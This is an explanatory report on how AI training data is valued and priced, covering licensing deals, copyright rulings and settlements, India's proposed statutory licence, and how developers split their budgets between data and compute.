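A dataset's value depends on what data the developer already has and what it wants the model to do, as with the chemistry problems in the first section. When Wang and colleagues tested on mathematical text, scientific papers from the arXiv repository accounted for a far larger share of the value than of the training data.

A dataset's value also changes as the model learns. In the same run, general web pages helped at first, probably because the model learned basic grammar and common knowledge from them. Their value then turned negative before settling near zero. A payment based on the finished model could leave out that early benefit.

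Matlin and colleagues distinguish what data contributed in the past from what more data of the same kind would add now. The past contribution matters to an author seeking compensation for a book, while a developer deciding whether to buy the sequel needs to know what it would add. A model may have the least left to learn from the examples that influenced it most. Other data become useful only after the model has learned enough to make sense of them.

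A dataset's value also depends on how much compute the developer has. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* reports that developers can reuse scarce data 15 to 20 times when they mix it with other text. The best number of repetitions depends on the amount of scarce data, the compute budget and the size of the model. Repetition lets a developer get more training from a small dataset, which lowers the price they should pay for more data of the same kind.

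### Why quality may matter more near the frontier

He, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, connect the market in which developers sell models with the one in which they buy data. In the first market, workers with different skills subscribe to a model if it raises their output by more than it costs. In the second, the developer buys training data. Scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the data and compute that go into it, join the two:

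z = 1 − (K + 1)^(−q)

Here z is the share of tasks the model can do, K is compute and q is the quality of the data. Solving the formula for K gives (1 − z)^(−1/q) − 1, the compute the developer needs to reach a chosen z. The table compares free scraped data with better data, using illustrative qualities of 0.5 and 1.

| Tasks the model can do | Compute with scraped data | Compute with better data | Compute saved |
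|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 99 | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 9,999 | 99 | 9,900 |

A developer determined to reach that level would pay at most the value of the compute saved for the better data. At 50 percent, the better data is barely worth buying. At 99 percent, it is worth a hundred times the compute the developer would still have to use. He and colleagues suggest this is why bulk web text sells as a cheap commodity while developers pay a lot for specialist material.

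But the developer need not aim for 99 percent. In the same model, if a single developer serves workers whose skills are evenly spread, going from 90 to 99 percent raises revenue by only about a fifth, while the compute bill with scraped data rises a hundredfold. Most developers would settle for a less capable model, and then the better data is worth only the extra profit it makes possible, as with Alder's chemistry problems in the first section. The 9,900 applies only in a market so large that reaching 99 percent would be profitable even with scraped data.

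The model also assumes that a developer uses one source of data for the whole run, so q describes the entire training corpus. The steep rise in value therefore applies to improving the corpus as a whole. It does not imply that one more good document is worth more to a frontier developer, who may already have a similar one.

### Proposals to pay by measured contribution

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models*, propose that a marketplace should estimate how much value each dataset would add to each buyer's model and show the estimates to everyone. The most a buyer will pay is the smaller of that added value and the buyer's remaining budget. The seller charges whichever of these maximums brings in the most revenue. If two developers would pay at most 6 and 2, the seller earns 6 by charging 6 and only 4 by charging 2. If a developer has already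 bought one dataset and a second would add nothing to its model, the second dataset's owner can charge it nothing.

One simulation used three small models as buyers of mathematical, medical and physical-reasoning examples. Buyers that chose examples with an influence score or with BM25 ended up with better models than buyers that valued every example equally, and those using the influence score paid less than those using BM25. A second simulation followed two buyers and ten sellers for 100 rounds. When buyers paid a low flat price, as annotation platforms often do, sellers left and the supply collapsed. With fairshare prices the sellers stayed, and the richer buyer did best in the long run.

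The first result is a useful reason to measure data before buying it. The second depends heavily on an assumption about how sellers behave. In the simulation, a seller who gets half the fair price has a 50 percent chance of staying for the next round, so the chance of still being there after ten such rounds is about one in a thousand. Real annotators with few other jobs may stay much longer. The "fair" price is also the one that earns the seller most, so a lone buyer whose budget is larger than its gain from the data pays the full value of that gain.

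In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, a June 2026 essay in Harvard Business Review, Weyl and Castro Fernandez propose valuing training data with two things that developers already produce, because they consider document-by-document valuation impractical. They would use the data mixture, the proportions in which a developer blends its sources, to divide the money among those sources, and the developer's scaling laws to work out how much money there is to divide. If 1 percent more data raises a model's value by 0.3 percent, for example, paying for every token at its marginal value would give data owners 30 percent of the model's value.

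The mixture is evidence of what each source is worth, because a developer that blends its sources well gets the same benefit from the last token of each, just as one that allocates its chips well gets the same benefit from the last hour in each use. Paying by the token therefore makes sense, at least for sources the developer can get in any quantity. It doesn't work for a scarce source, because the developer would use more if it could, so an extra token is worth more than the mixture implies. If the developer trains on the same tokens repeatedly, it is also unclear how many to count. Duplicates are another problem. If A and B are copies and the developer deletes B, then trains on equal parts of A and C, it would pay the owners of A and C equally and B's owner nothing, even though it may have kept A rather than B by accident.

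These drawbacks may be acceptable, since the method is cheap to run and the aim is a rough division among kinds of contributors. Measuring contributions more precisely would not necessarily raise contributors' combined income. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that shares AI revenue with two creators, one of whom makes better work. Paying them in proportion to their contribution to the AI model's quality, instead of equally, moves money to the better creator but leaves their combined income the same.

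### Manipulation, private information and money

When sellers are paid according to a score, they have a reason to raise it. Suppose A's owner submits a second copy under another name. There are now three identical datasets, each with a Shapley value of 2, so A's owner collects 4 and B's owner drops from 3 to 2. Developers can delete exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to catch. The Shapley value also treats an original and a good imitation alike, so somebody has to decide by other means whether the imitator deserves to be paid.

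A seller could also write documents that resemble the developer's test questions. Yu and colleagues added documents that copied the form of their test questions but contained none of the answers, and TRAK's success rate fell to nearly zero. They did this to diagnose the methods, but a seller who could guess the questions could do it for profit. Keeping the test secret would help, although sellers could not then check their own scores.

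The developer has its own advantage, because it can measure a dataset's quality better than the owner can. In their paper, He and colleagues assume that developers can judge a dataset by training on small samples, while its owner has only a rough idea of its quality. Suppose there are 100 owners, half of them with excellent data, and their own guesses are right 80 percent of the time. Ten owners will have excellent data but believe it is poor, and the developer can buy from them at a low price. Independent testing would shrink this advantage and provide some of the openness that Zhang and colleagues assume in their marketplace.

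Even an exact, honestly reported score measures performance on a test, and test points don't convert into dollars at a fixed rate. Zhang and colleagues put their scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and treat them as money. In He and colleagues' model of two competing developers, the leader's price can exceed the cost of serving a user by no more than its lead in capability. Suppose dataset C raises the share of tasks a model completes from 70 to 73 percent. The value of that three-point gain depends on the rival's score. If the rival is at 80 percent, C earns the developer nothing. If the rival is at 72 percent, C turns a product that nobody would pay for into the market leader, and the developer can charge for a one-point lead. If the rival is at 60 percent, C extends the developer's lead from ten points to thirteen.

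Woahn (2026), in *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content*, concludes that publishers should seek income from the use of models, because customers pay to have problems solved and don't care about the training data. Woahn's company helps publishers earn money from AI, so Woahn has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Payment at the point of use does avoid the need to estimate a dollar value, since the customer's payment is already in dollars. But the developer must still work out which of its data sources earned the money.

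## What have developers paid for data, and why do owners and developers disagree?

Owners and developers usually negotiate without measuring what the data would add to a model. The price depends more on what each side would lose by walking away. Many of the terms stay private. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas gathered 24 deals made between 2020 and 2025 from company filings, announcements and news reports. The table shows six of them.

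| Seller | Buyer | What the buyer gets | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | News archives and articles | More than $250 million over five years |
| Reddit | Google | Feed of users' posts | About $60 million a year |
| New York Times | Amazon | News, recipes and sport | $20–25 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith | OpenAI | Magazine archives | At least $16 million a year |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title |
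| Freepik | Unnamed AI firms | About 200 million images | About $6 million (2–4 cents an image) |

Few of these prices are for training alone. Amazon can also use New York Times articles for summaries on Alexa, its voice assistant, and Google can use Reddit's feed for search. The News Corp deal is exclusive, which raises the price, and OpenAI pays part of it in credits for its own software. If $50 million of the $250 million were credits that cost OpenAI $20 million to honour, the deal would cost it $220 million.

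Oderinwale and Kazlauskas sort the market into five pricing mechanisms. With per-unit pricing, the buyer pays by the book, music track or minute of video, which suits material that comes in similar pieces. With aggregate licensing, the usual form for big deals, the buyer pays a fixed fee for access to a whole archive or feed for a set time. With service-based pricing, the buyer pays a company such as Scale AI to label or clean data. With commissioning, the buyer pays people to create data that does not exist yet. Open commons are public datasets, such as the free web archive Common Crawl, that limit what anyone can charge for similar material. They also describe implicit exchange, in which people let a platform train on what they type in return for a free service, and call it a fifth mechanism too, although it is the sixth they list.

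Commissioning training data is a large business. Mercor, which hires experts to write training examples, had annualized revenue of about $450 million in 2025, roughly four times what News Corp and Reddit together receive each year from the deals in the table. This compares a whole company's revenue with two contracts, but it fits the idea that developers pay most readily for data they cannot copy from the web.

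### Who gets the money

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that only 7 of the 24 deals pay the people who made the data. HarperCollins splits its $5,000 equally with the author, and the French newspaper Le Monde gives its journalists a quarter of its AI revenue, a share they won through their union. News Corp's journalists, Reddit's users and the researchers who publish with Wiley get nothing.

The evidence that creators go unpaid is weaker than "17 out of 24" suggests. Only nine of those 17 entries record no payment to creators. The rest include deals with unclear terms, a free dataset, a company takeover and a legal settlement. Among licences with a clear answer, nine pay creators nothing and seven pay them something. The creators who receive nothing from these deals are also in different positions. A News Corp journalist has already earned a salary for writing the article, and the company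 normally owns the copyright. A Reddit user wrote for nothing and agreed to terms of service that let the platform sell the posts.

Individuals seldom deal with developers directly because their work is worth too little to justify a contract. Suppose a blog post would add 10 cents to a model's value and a contract costs $50 to draw up. Both sides could gain from a sale, but it will not happen unless an intermediary bundles thousands of posts, and the intermediary can keep most of the money.

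### Why the Anthropic settlement is not a licence price

The largest payment on record for text is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers in 2025. That June, William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, had ruled that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. He did not extend that protection to the books Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, and ordered a trial over them, but Anthropic settled before the trial.

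The settlement covers 482,460 books, which works out to about $3,000 each. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the payment at $3,127 a book even after legal fees and other costs, because owners claimed only 91 percent of the books. A publisher that still holds the rights normally takes half.

That figure is close to the price per book that Microsoft paid HarperCollins, but Anthropic did not buy a licence. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), owners gave up claims over copying before 25 August 2025. They kept any claims over later conduct and over what Anthropic's models produce, and Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. The company told the court that it had not trained any of its commercially released models on the two pirate collections. If so, the books it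 paid for added nothing to the products it sells.

The $1.5 billion settlement was based on the law on damages. American courts can award a fixed sum per infringed work without proof of loss, ordinarily at least $750 and, for wilful infringement, up to $150,000. For 482,460 books, that comes to between $362 million and $72 billion. The court weighed the settlement against the chance that the authors would lose at trial, or win a verdict so large that a higher court would strike it down. Each eligible book receives the same amount, whether it is a bestseller or a forgotten textbook, and a book whose copyright was not registered in time receives nothing.

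Alsup's ruling also implies a much lower price for the right to train. He allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. If a used copy costs $15, for example, this route costs one two-hundredth of $3,000, plus the scanning. A developer that trusted the ruling would pay more only for something extra, such as clean digital files, permission to quote or protection from a lawsuit. Microsoft agreed to pay $5,000 a title in November 2024, before the ruling.

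The high claim rate also doesn't show that authors would have sold at $3,000, because they were choosing between the money and suing Anthropic on their own. Owners of 1,802 works opted out in time, and Writer Beware reports that 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own cases. By early September 2026, a class member who thought the payments were too small had appealed, as had law firms seeking a share of the fees.

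### What the text would cost to write again

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, use the cost-based approach, estimating what a developer would have to pay people to write a training dataset from scratch. They deliberately keep the estimate low by assuming that people write 30 words a minute, about the speed of slow typing with no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At those rates, writing a thousand words costs $2.14 and writing a trillion costs $2.1 billion.

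They applied this to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and compared the result with each model's estimated training cost. For most, the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. The cost of the text would exceed a tenth of annual revenue at eight of the ten companies they examined, and all of it at three.

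This is surely too low as an estimate of labour. The method gives a value of $150 for a 70,000-word novel and $85,560 for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, whose fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce before printing.

But replacement cost can be far above what the text is worth to a developer, as it is for the companies with too little revenue to pay it. It limits what a buyer will pay only when the buyer would otherwise replace the data. If a dataset would cost $10 billion to rewrite and the finished model would earn $3 billion, the developer would never commission the writing. It would pay at most $3 billion for all its data, and less if it could manage with public-domain text or train several times on a smaller dataset.

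The method also puts a price on every word, including those in the fiftieth report of the same football match, from which a model learns almost nothing new. The ratio depends on compute as much as on data, so halving the training bill doubles the ratio even if the text stays the same.

Kandpal and Raffel mainly ask what developers owe to writers, and for that question the labour matters even if no buyer would pay for it. They also give a good example of the opposing view. A software engineer reads a blog post about a programming language, uses it to speed up her company's product and gets a raise, and few people think she owes the blogger a share. The comparison is weaker when the learner sells a substitute for the blog to millions of people, which is why much of the legal argument is about whether models take customers from the writers whose work they were trained on.

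### Bargaining when the data might be free

Suppose a newspaper's archive would add $10 million to a developer's profit, and the resulting chatbot would cost the newspaper $4 million in lost subscriptions. If the newspaper could stop the developer from using the archive, its willingness to accept would be $4 million and the developer's willingness to pay would be $10 million. Any price in between would leave both better off. If the law let the developer use the archive without paying, the price would be zero and the newspaper would still lose $4 million.

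Most negotiations happen while nobody knows which of these rules applies. Suppose both sides think the newspaper has a 30 percent chance of winning $10 million in court, and a trial would cost each side $1 million. Using the archive without permission would then cost the developer $4 million on average, and suing would earn the newspaper $2 million, so they can agree on any fee between those amounts. Even a $4 million fee would only cover the newspaper's loss, and it would be less than half of what the archive is worth to the developer.

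Now suppose the newspaper puts its chances of winning in court at 60 percent and the developer puts them at 10 percent. The newspaper expects $5 million from a lawsuit, while the developer expects unlicensed use to cost it $2 million. No fee suits both, so they go to court, even if they agree about what the archive adds to the model.

Developers can most easily avoid paying for text that has been on the open web for years. DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper from the Indian government department responsible for copyright, notes that organisations such as Common Crawl have already collected much of the internet, so developers could use those collections instead of buying licences. Owners have more to sell when they control new or private data. A developer that already has Reddit's old posts still needs Reddit to supply new ones if Reddit can block the developer's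 crawlers.

Sometimes no price suits both the owner and the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to train a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, the research service owned by Thomson Reuters. The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) recounts that Thomson Reuters refused to license it. ROSS aimed to replace Westlaw, so the licence could have cost Thomson Reuters more than a small company could pay.

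Competition among owners of similar data also pushes prices down. Sy Damle, a former US Copyright Office official, told a House committee in 2023 that the supply of training data is effectively unlimited, so no single owner could demand more than a nominal payment. His argument describes ordinary web text well but fits specialist archives and live feeds much less well, which may be why developers have licensed those instead.

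### When other people's data gives yours away

*Too Much Data* (2022), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar, gives another reason for low prices, on the seller's side. It models a platform that buys personal data from users whose information is related, so each person who sells also reveals something about the others.

Suppose two sisters have similar health, and each would want $100 to let a company learn about hers. Once one sister sells her records, the company can guess most of what it wants to know about the other. The second sister then has perhaps $20 worth of privacy left to protect, so she will accept $20. If each expects the other to sell, both accept $20. The company pays $40 in total, the sisters lose privacy they valued at $200, and both would have been better off if neither had sold.

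Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that prices in such a market are too low and that people share too much. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. Their model is about privacy, but similar reasoning applies to text. Copyright protects the wording of a news story but not its facts. If nine newspapers have licensed their reports of an election, the tenth can't keep the result out of a chatbot by refusing, so refusing saves it few readers and it will accept a low price. Each newspaper's sale therefore lowers the price the others will accept, even though all ten may still lose readers to the chatbot.

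The tenth newspaper could ask for more if it knew what the others had received, but it usually doesn't know because most data contracts are private. Even Le Monde, which announced the share its journalists would get, did not disclose the total. Developers buy often and see many sellers' terms, while a publisher might negotiate two or three such deals in a decade. Both sides also have a legal reason to keep terms private. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), a law firm's analysis, advises both sides of any training-data deal that its terms may become evidence in a fair-use case. A developer that pays for training rights helps to show that a market for them exists.

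### Does a lost licence fee count as harm?

American judges weigh four factors when deciding whether a use is fair, including its effect on the market for the original work. An author might argue that a developer who trained on her book without permission cost her a $3,000 licence fee. This argument raises what lawyers call the circularity problem, because she lost the fee only if the developer needed a licence, which is what the court is trying to decide.

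Two San Francisco judges rejected the lost-fee argument in June 2025. According to Baker Botts, Judge Alsup assumed for the sake of argument in the Anthropic case that a market for training rights in books might develop, but held that copyright law did not entitle authors to that market. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a suit by thirteen authors over its Llama models, and held that it was irrelevant whether such a market existed.

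The best argument for the developers' position is that an owner can always claim a lost fee. A critic who quotes a novel could have paid to quote it, and so could a parodist. If every missing fee counted as harm, the market-harm factor in fair use would favour the owner in every case, including the ones fair use exists to protect.

Owners can answer that a market for their data now exists, since developers have signed contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Ignoring those contracts is also circular, because developers who may train without paying have little reason to buy licences, and the lack of sales then looks like proof that owners have lost nothing.

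The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit sided with the owner, Thomson Reuters, on 29 September 2026, in the first federal appeals ruling on AI training and fair use. After Thomson Reuters turned it down, ROSS had trained its tool on memos written from Westlaw's headnotes, editors' short summaries of points of law. The court found evidence that a market for licensing headnotes as training text was "rapidly developing". It did not matter that Thomson Reuters had never licensed them to anyone, because the company was using them to train its own products.

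Baker Botts observes that the court did not discuss circularity, and suggests that the rulings may be compatible because they concerned different kinds of use. The California judges considered training a language model highly transformative, meaning that it put the books to a new purpose. The Third Circuit considered ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best", since ROSS was building another legal research service. Licensing evidence might therefore matter only when the use isn't very transformative. That would hurt authors suing over chatbots, though no appeals court has adopted the distinction. The Third Circuit noted that ROSS's tool could not generate new text, and did not rule on generative models.

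Chhabria ruled for the developer, but he also wrote that training on protected books without permission will often be illegal and that companies will generally need to pay, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). He was concerned that a flood of machine-written books would take sales from human authors, but the thirteen authors who sued had offered no meaningful evidence of this. A future plaintiff might provide that evidence with sales figures. Claims based on lost sales also avoid the circularity problem, because an author can lose sales whether or not she had a right to charge for training.

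The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, took a middle position in its May 2025 report, concluding that some training is fair use and some is not. It thought unlicensed training should count against a developer where suitable licences are available, and that it was too early for the government to step in. DPIIT cites the report for the view that voluntary licensing cannot be scaled up to cover AI training.

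The main American cases are still open. In September, OpenAI asked a New York court to rule that its training was fair use, and the court had not decided by early November. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that the suit against Meta continues over a claim that the company uploaded pirated books while downloading them. Thomson Reuters' case against ROSS has gone back to Delaware for a trial on damages, although ROSS has closed.

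If courts start to price training rights, Baker Botts expects disputes like those over patent royalties, in which judges ask what the two sides would have agreed to and look for comparable licences. An author who cited the HarperCollins price would have to show that her book was similar and that the $5,000 was for training, even though the deal also limits how much of a book Microsoft's models may reproduce. The $3,000 from the Anthropic settlement would be an even worse comparison, because a federal appeals court has warned in patent cases that "litigation itself can skew the results of the hypothetical negotiation."

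### Letting the government set the price

India has considered replacing negotiation with a mandatory licence. Under the plan in DPIIT's December 2025 paper, developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not refuse. Developers would pay a percentage of the revenue from their models to a central body run by rightsholders' organisations, which would pass the money on to owners. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and courts could review it. The royalty would fall due only once a developer began to make money from its model, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026).

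The first argument for the plan is that no developer can negotiate with every owner, since DPIIT estimates there could be a billion of them. A single payment would also spare new companies a cost that established ones avoided by collecting their data early. Small authors, who could never win a contract on their own, would be entitled to a share if they registered.

Another economic argument for charging a percentage of revenue is that it raises money without discouraging developers from using more data. Data is non-rival, so a fee for each document makes developers leave out text they could have used at no cost to anyone. A percentage of revenue does not rise when a developer adds another document.

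The same feature means the payment has little to do with what any work contributes. A developer whose revenue doubles because it bought better chips would pay twice as much for the same text. The amounts could also be tiny. At a rate of 2 percent, for example, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $10 million, which comes to $2 per work if split equally among 5 million registered works. An owner whose minimum price was far higher could not refuse.

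*Gen AI, Copyrights, and Hybrid Licensing in India*, by the Indian law firm BananaIP, argues that much of the money might never reach authors, because publishers, producers and record labels own many of the copyrights. Authors in fields without a collecting society might receive nothing. *Sovereign AI vs. global giants* (Bose, 2026) reports a broader worry that the system would burden Indian laboratories and favour large foreign companies. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented on the committee. It wanted developers to be able to train for free on any work they could lawfully access, unless the owner opted out. The majority replied that small creators often wouldn't know they could opt out, and couldn't check whether developers had respected their choice.

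The plan has since stalled. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using articles by ANI, an Indian news agency, and took the provisional view that training counted as fair dealing, India's narrower version of fair use. The judge wrote that building a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from many sources, as Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. The court used this argument to justify no payment, whereas DPIIT had used it to justify a compulsory payment instead of individual licences. The court also gave weight to the lack of evidence that ANI had lost subscribers or revenue.

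ANI has appealed, and The Legal 500's *Can A Publisher Say No To AI?* (2026) notes that the court's findings do not bind the final judgment. While those findings stand, developers in India have less reason to accept a royalty. Members of DPIIT's committee told Hindustan Times (*Government panel to study AI-copyright hasn’t met since June*, 2026) that, as of October, it had not met since June and had published no revised plan. One member said unpaid training had probably become the status quo and the public was not pushing back much.

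## How should a developer split a budget between data and compute?

A developer with a fixed budget gets the best model when the last dollar spent on data improves the model as much as the last dollar spent on compute. The first section used the same rule to divide chip-hours among customers and researchers. Data and compute have different prices, so the developer needs to know what each costs and how much a little more of it would improve the model.

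### A simple case

Suppose that a model's quality, Q, depends on compute, C, and data, D, in this way:

Q = C^0.6 × D^0.2

Economists call such a formula a production function and its exponents elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues define an elasticity as the percentage change in an output when one input grows by 1 percent. Here, 1 percent more compute raises quality by 0.6 percent, and 1 percent more data raises it by 0.2 percent.

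A developer with $100 million should spend $75 million on compute and $25 million on data. At that split, 1 percent more compute costs $750,000 and raises quality by 0.6 percent, while 1 percent more data costs $250,000 and raises quality by 0.2 percent, so either input adds 0.8 percent to quality per million dollars. At an even split, the last dollar spent on compute would add three times as much to quality as the last dollar spent on data, and the model would be about 10 percent worse.

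Each input's share of the budget is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents, so compute gets 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or three quarters, whatever chips and data cost. Prices determine only how much each share buys. At $50 an example, the $25 million for data buys 500,000 examples. If the price doubles, the same money buys 250,000 examples. The developer can still buy as much compute as before, but quality falls by 13 percent.

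The shares stay constant because the formula lets extra compute make up for missing data at the same rate however scarce data becomes. In practice, a developer with too little text has to train on the same text repeatedly, and the model gains less from each additional pass.

### The 2022 result, when data was free

The best-known scaling law dates from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published what people now call the Chinchilla result, after the model they trained. Their formula is

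L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Training takes compute roughly in proportion to N × D, so a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) derives the condition for the best choice:

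α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The equal-return rule applies here too. Adding one percent more parameters requires as much extra compute as adding one percent more text, so at the best balance between the two, each reduces the loss equally.

According to *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), Hoffmann and colleagues found that many of the leading models before 2022 were trained on too little text for their size. If the exponents for model size and text in their loss formula are equal, a developer with four times the compute should double both the size of the model and the amount of text. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula for the loss but gives the same best split.

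The Chinchilla formula assumes that the developer pays for compute but not data, and can always find more text that the model has not seen. That was a reasonable approximation when developers could scrape most of the text they needed from the web.

### Adding a price for data

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, extend the formula to data that costs money. They separate D, the number of unique tokens, from T, the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats. T ÷ D is therefore the number of passes over the data. Their formula is

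L(N, D, T) = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and h measures how far the training falls short. The first term of h is large when the model is too small, and the second is large when training is too short. The third grows when a large model trains on few unique tokens, because the model memorises those tokens instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. The fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the loss between E and L₀.

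The developer's spending is

budget = ρ_D × D + ρ_C × k × N × T

Here ρ_D is the price of a unique token, ρ_C is the price of one arithmetic operation, and k is the number of operations per parameter per token, often taken to be 6. The developer pays for each unique token once, and pays for compute every time the model trains on it. At the best split,

(∂L/∂N)/(ρ_C k T) = (∂L/∂D)/ρ_D = (∂L/∂T)/(ρ_C k N)

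The three fractions are the change in loss per dollar from a larger model, more unique data and longer training. The prices affect the split through their ratio, η = ρ_D/ρ_C, which is the number of operations that the price of one token would buy.

Bryant and Liu work through an example with a budget that would pay for about 10²² operations. If data is free, the best plan is to train a model with 5.2 billion parameters once on 320 billion tokens. If a token costs 10¹⁰ times as much as an operation, a ratio they label web text, the developer buys 120 billion tokens, goes over them 2.7 times and spends 12 percent of the budget on data. The loss hardly changes. At a ratio of 10¹², which they label licensed text, the developer buys 6.3 billion tokens, goes over them 80 times and spends 63 percent on data. At 10¹³, which they label expert work or simulations, the developer trains a model with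 only 210 million parameters, goes over 860 million tokens 1,250 times and spends 86 percent on data. The loss rises from 2.14 to 2.66, so the typical probability the model gives the correct next token falls from about 12 percent to 7 percent.

In the simple case, if the price of data rose a thousandfold, a developer would buy a thousandth as much and spend the same share of the budget on it. Here the developer would cut purchases only about 140-fold, because repeating text is a poor substitute for new text, so data's share of the budget would rise.

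The large-scale example is illustrative, because Bryant and Liu chose the constants in the memorisation term to make it matter at this scale rather than measuring them. Their own experiments used small models that learned to recognise handwritten digits and photographs, simulate fluid flow and write children's stories. The largest story model had 29 million parameters, and all the training took about 206 GPU-hours. They also fitted the formula to five published sets of language-model runs, with models of up to 16 billion parameters. Across all nine sets, it predicted held-out results better than five rival formulas in 16 of 18 tests.

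One of the two failures was on the most expensive story-writing runs, where a formula designed for repeated data had less than half the error. Only one of the five published sets included repeated data. The general shape of the formula is well supported, but the figure of 1,250 passes is not. The mixture experiments described earlier found that developers could reuse scarce data about 15 to 20 times.

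The price labels are also far below what people charge. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives ranges for chip speed and rent that include a chip running at a quarter of its peak speed for $2 an hour. At that speed and rent, a ratio of 10¹³ comes to about $22 per million tokens (roughly 750,000 words). Kandpal and Raffel's minimum-wage typists would cost $1,600 for that many words, and books at HarperCollins's price would cost more than $50,000. Developers would not buy a whole pre-training corpus at such prices. They would use cheap text for most of training and buy small amounts of expensive data for particular skills, so they have to apply the rule to each kind of data separately.

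### Data and chips already paid for

A developer that already owns some data should ignore what it paid for that data. Bryant and Liu show that it should act as if it had a larger budget and had already spent part of it on that data. In the simple case, a developer with $90 million in cash and data that would cost $10 million to buy today should still spend $75 million on compute and the other $15 million on more data. If it had $60 million in cash and $40 million worth of data, it would already hold more data than the best plan requires, so it should use all of the data and spend the cash on compute.

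Developers order chips early, so their supply may be fixed by the time they choose datasets. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. When supply is fixed, the right price for a GPU-hour is its shadow price. In the first section's example, the shadow price was $6 and the lease price was $2. A developer that used the $2 figure would repeat old data too often and buy too little new data.

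### What AI companies spend

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three developers, Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research and development compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
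| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included in staff | 27% | 15% |

The two Chinese companies' figures come from documents they published when they listed their shares. Anthropic's come from press reports of its projections, and its own prospectus has since given higher totals. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts the company's 2025 operating expenses at $12.65 billion, of which $7.33 billion, or 58 percent, went to compute and infrastructure. The share in Epoch AI's breakdown is 70 percent. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use.

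None of these breakdowns has a line for data. Licence fees could come under "other", and data cleaners' wages would come under staff. Denain and Wu count the generation of synthetic data (training examples written by a model) as research compute. They estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 10 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. Any comparison of data with "training compute" therefore depends heavily on whether training compute includes experiments as well as final runs.

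### Estimates of the data budget

Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* uses the revenues of data-labelling companies to estimate what developers spent on human-made data in 2024. The total was about 3.1 times the compute cost of the final training runs for six leading models. If final runs are 10 to 23 percent of research compute, as Denain and Wu estimate, labelled data would make up roughly a quarter to two fifths of combined spending on data and research compute. This share is probably too high, since the labelling companies also had customers other than the six developers.

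Vendor revenue is also an uncertain measure. Zhu and Kang quote $870 million for Scale AI's 2024 revenue, while SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts it above $1.4 billion.

An OpenAI forecast gives data a much lower share. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* reports that the company expected to spend $500 million in a year on training data. If the year was 2026, that is 1 percent of the roughly $50 billion of compute OpenAI had committed to, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. However, the $50 billion includes compute for serving customers, and the $500 million may leave out some payments to the experts who write and grade examples.

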